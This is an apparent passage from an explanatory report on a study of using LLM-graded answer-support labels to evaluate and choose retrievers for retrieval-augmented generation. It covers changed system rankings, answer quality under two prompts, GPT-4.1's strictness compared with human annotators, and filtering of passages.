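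When Qwen3-30B and Llama 3-8B graded the same passages as GPT-4.1, each model's grades also changed the order of the systems on every collection. The same system came first under all three models' grades on three collections, and under two models' grades on the other two collections.

### Does the new winner give better answers?

To test whether the new order was a better guide, Ghosh and colleagues used 18 topics from the TREC RAG evaluation of 2025 and 11 retrieval systems from different teams. They chose the system with the highest NDCG@30 on some of the topics, once with the original labels and once with the answer-support labels. Gemma3-27B then answered the remaining topics from the passages each chosen system had found. Each answer was scored by the share of vital nuggets (the facts an answer most needs) that it fully supported.

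Gemma wrote the answers using two prompts. The standard one told it to answer as fully as the passages allowed, cite every factual statement and say what was missing. The other also asked it to cover more of the distinct facts and to represent disagreements between passages. Two models scored the answers separately.

| Prompt for the answer | Model scoring the answers | Change in score from using answer support | 95% confidence interval |
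|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Qwen3-30B | −0.0065 | −0.0617 to +0.0497 |
| Standard | Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0018 | −0.0235 to +0.0260 |
| Broader coverage | Qwen3-30B | +0.0583 | +0.0202 to +0.1069 |
| Broader coverage | Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0324 | +0.0072 to +0.0588 |

With the standard prompt, choosing a retriever by answer support made no difference on average, although the two sets of labels led to different choices in four of the five rounds. With the broader prompt, choosing by answer support raised the share of vital facts by about six points according to Qwen and three according to Claude.

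Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the value of the labels depends on how the answering model uses the evidence. That is plausible, but the confidence intervals under the two prompts overlap for each scoring model, and 18 topics are too few to show how much the prompt matters. The broader prompt was also not their first choice, and on four trial topics it had covered fewer vital facts than the standard one.

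Correct labels can still lead to a bad choice of retriever, because each label describes a single passage and the answer depends on the whole set. Suppose someone asks when the right to buy started and which tenants qualified. One retriever returns five passages that all give the date as 1980. Another returns one passage with the date, one with the rules for tenants, and three that don't help. The first retriever scores higher because it has five supporting passages instead of two, but only the second provides a complete answer.

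Showing that a label is sound for one purpose, such as recognising passages with evidence, doesn't show that it is sound for the next, such as choosing a retriever. Ghosh and colleagues call this general difficulty the *validity-composition problem*.

Their attempt to predict answer quality is another example. Across the 11 systems, the ranking by answer support was closer to the ranking by answer quality than the ranking by relevance was. Kendall's τ rose from 0.24 to 0.35 with Qwen's scores and to 0.42 with Claude's, though both increases could be chance. The researchers then tried to predict the score of each system's answer on a topic they had left out, using the relationship between retrieval scores and answer scores on the other 17. They measured the predictions with

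R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. With the standard prompt, R² for answer support was about −0.08 with Qwen's scores and −0.05 with Claude's. Relevance did no better. The researchers also varied which models wrote the answers and which checked their grounding, and all 60 linear fits had a negative R². Allowing for curved relationships produced a few positive values, but none above 0.007.

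Predicting the result on a single new topic is harder than finding the best retriever on average, because each topic's result depends heavily on how the answering model uses the passages retrieved for it. Retrieval scores may therefore still be useful for comparing systems over many topics, despite the failure to predict single-topic results. But a high score on one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to it.

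### Was GPT-4.1 right about the passages?

To check GPT-4.1's grades, Ghosh and colleagues had two people grade 60 passages picked as a difficult test. GPT-4.1, Qwen and Llama had agreed about whether the passage supported an answer on half of them and disagreed on the other half. GPT-4.1 agreed with one annotator on 73.3% of the 60 passages and with the other on 68.3%. The annotators gave the same grade to 93.5% of all the passages they read for the study, so people can largely agree on this judgement.

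Most of the clear errors were rejections of useful passages. Both annotators accepted all 16 passages that the three models had accepted, but of the 14 that all three models had rejected, one annotator accepted 10 and the other 11. GPT-4.1 was therefore too strict, at least by these annotators' standard, and comparing its judgements with those of a second or third model didn't reveal these mistakes.

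On these 30 passages, GPT-4.1 agreed with the two annotators 20 and 19 times. A judge that accepted every passage would have agreed with them 26 and 27 times. GPT-4.1's average agreement with the annotators was higher on passages that the models disagreed about (77%) than on those where the models were unanimous (65%). The sample is small and deliberately unusual, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary search results. They do show that agreement between models is weak evidence that a rejected passage is useless.

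This strictness is unexpected, because Dewan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models judged relevance more generously than people did. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 graded claims that Gemma had extracted, while the annotators read the original text. A claim taken out of context may no longer seem to answer the question.

The strictness also affects the comparison of retrievers. When GPT-4.1 removed four fifths of the labels on NFCorpus, it probably removed many that were correct. Some retrievers may have ranked lower because they found good passages that GPT-4.1 failed to recognise.

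### Filtering the passages

In their last experiment, Ghosh and colleagues used the grades to decide which passages the answering model would read. For each of the 18 topics, they took the results of a retriever chosen using the original labels and removed the passages that GPT-4.1 had graded 0 or 1. They filled the gaps with supporting passages from further down the list, up to a limit of 20 passages or 12,000 tokens.

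The control was a random filter that removed passages with similar relevance grades, ranks and lengths. The researchers ran it 20 times per topic and averaged the scores. This control separates the effect of choosing passages by answer support from the effect of merely changing what the model reads.

The annotators also checked a sample of the passages on which GPT-4.1's filter and one run of the random filter differed. Of 15 passages that only GPT-4.1's filter kept, both annotators found 14 useful. Of 15 that only the random filter kept, they found 11 and 12 useful. Ghosh and colleagues take this to confirm that the filter favours useful evidence. The result points that way, but a difference of two or three passages out of 15 could easily be chance. Most of the passages in this sample that GPT-4.1's filter discarded were also useful.

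By Qwen3-30B's scores, the filter raised the share of vital facts in the answers by 0.0289, or about three percentage points (confidence interval 0.0051 to 0.0518), and the answers improved on 13 of the 18 topics. By Claude Sonnet 5's scores for the same answers, the share changed by −0.0003 (confidence interval −0.0162 to 0.0173), and the answers improved on eight topics, got worse on nine and stayed the same on one.

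A true gain of about one point would fit both intervals, so the two averages may be compatible. But the models agreed on whether the filter had helped or harmed the answer on only 8 of the 18 topics, and the correlation between the changes they found was 0.26. Even Qwen found no reliable improvement when it counted all the facts instead of only the vital ones, or when it checked whether the citations supported the answer.

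With so few topics, a few answers can change whether the filter appears to work. The annotators graded passages but not answers, so the study can't show whether Qwen or Claude was closer to what a person would have concluded.
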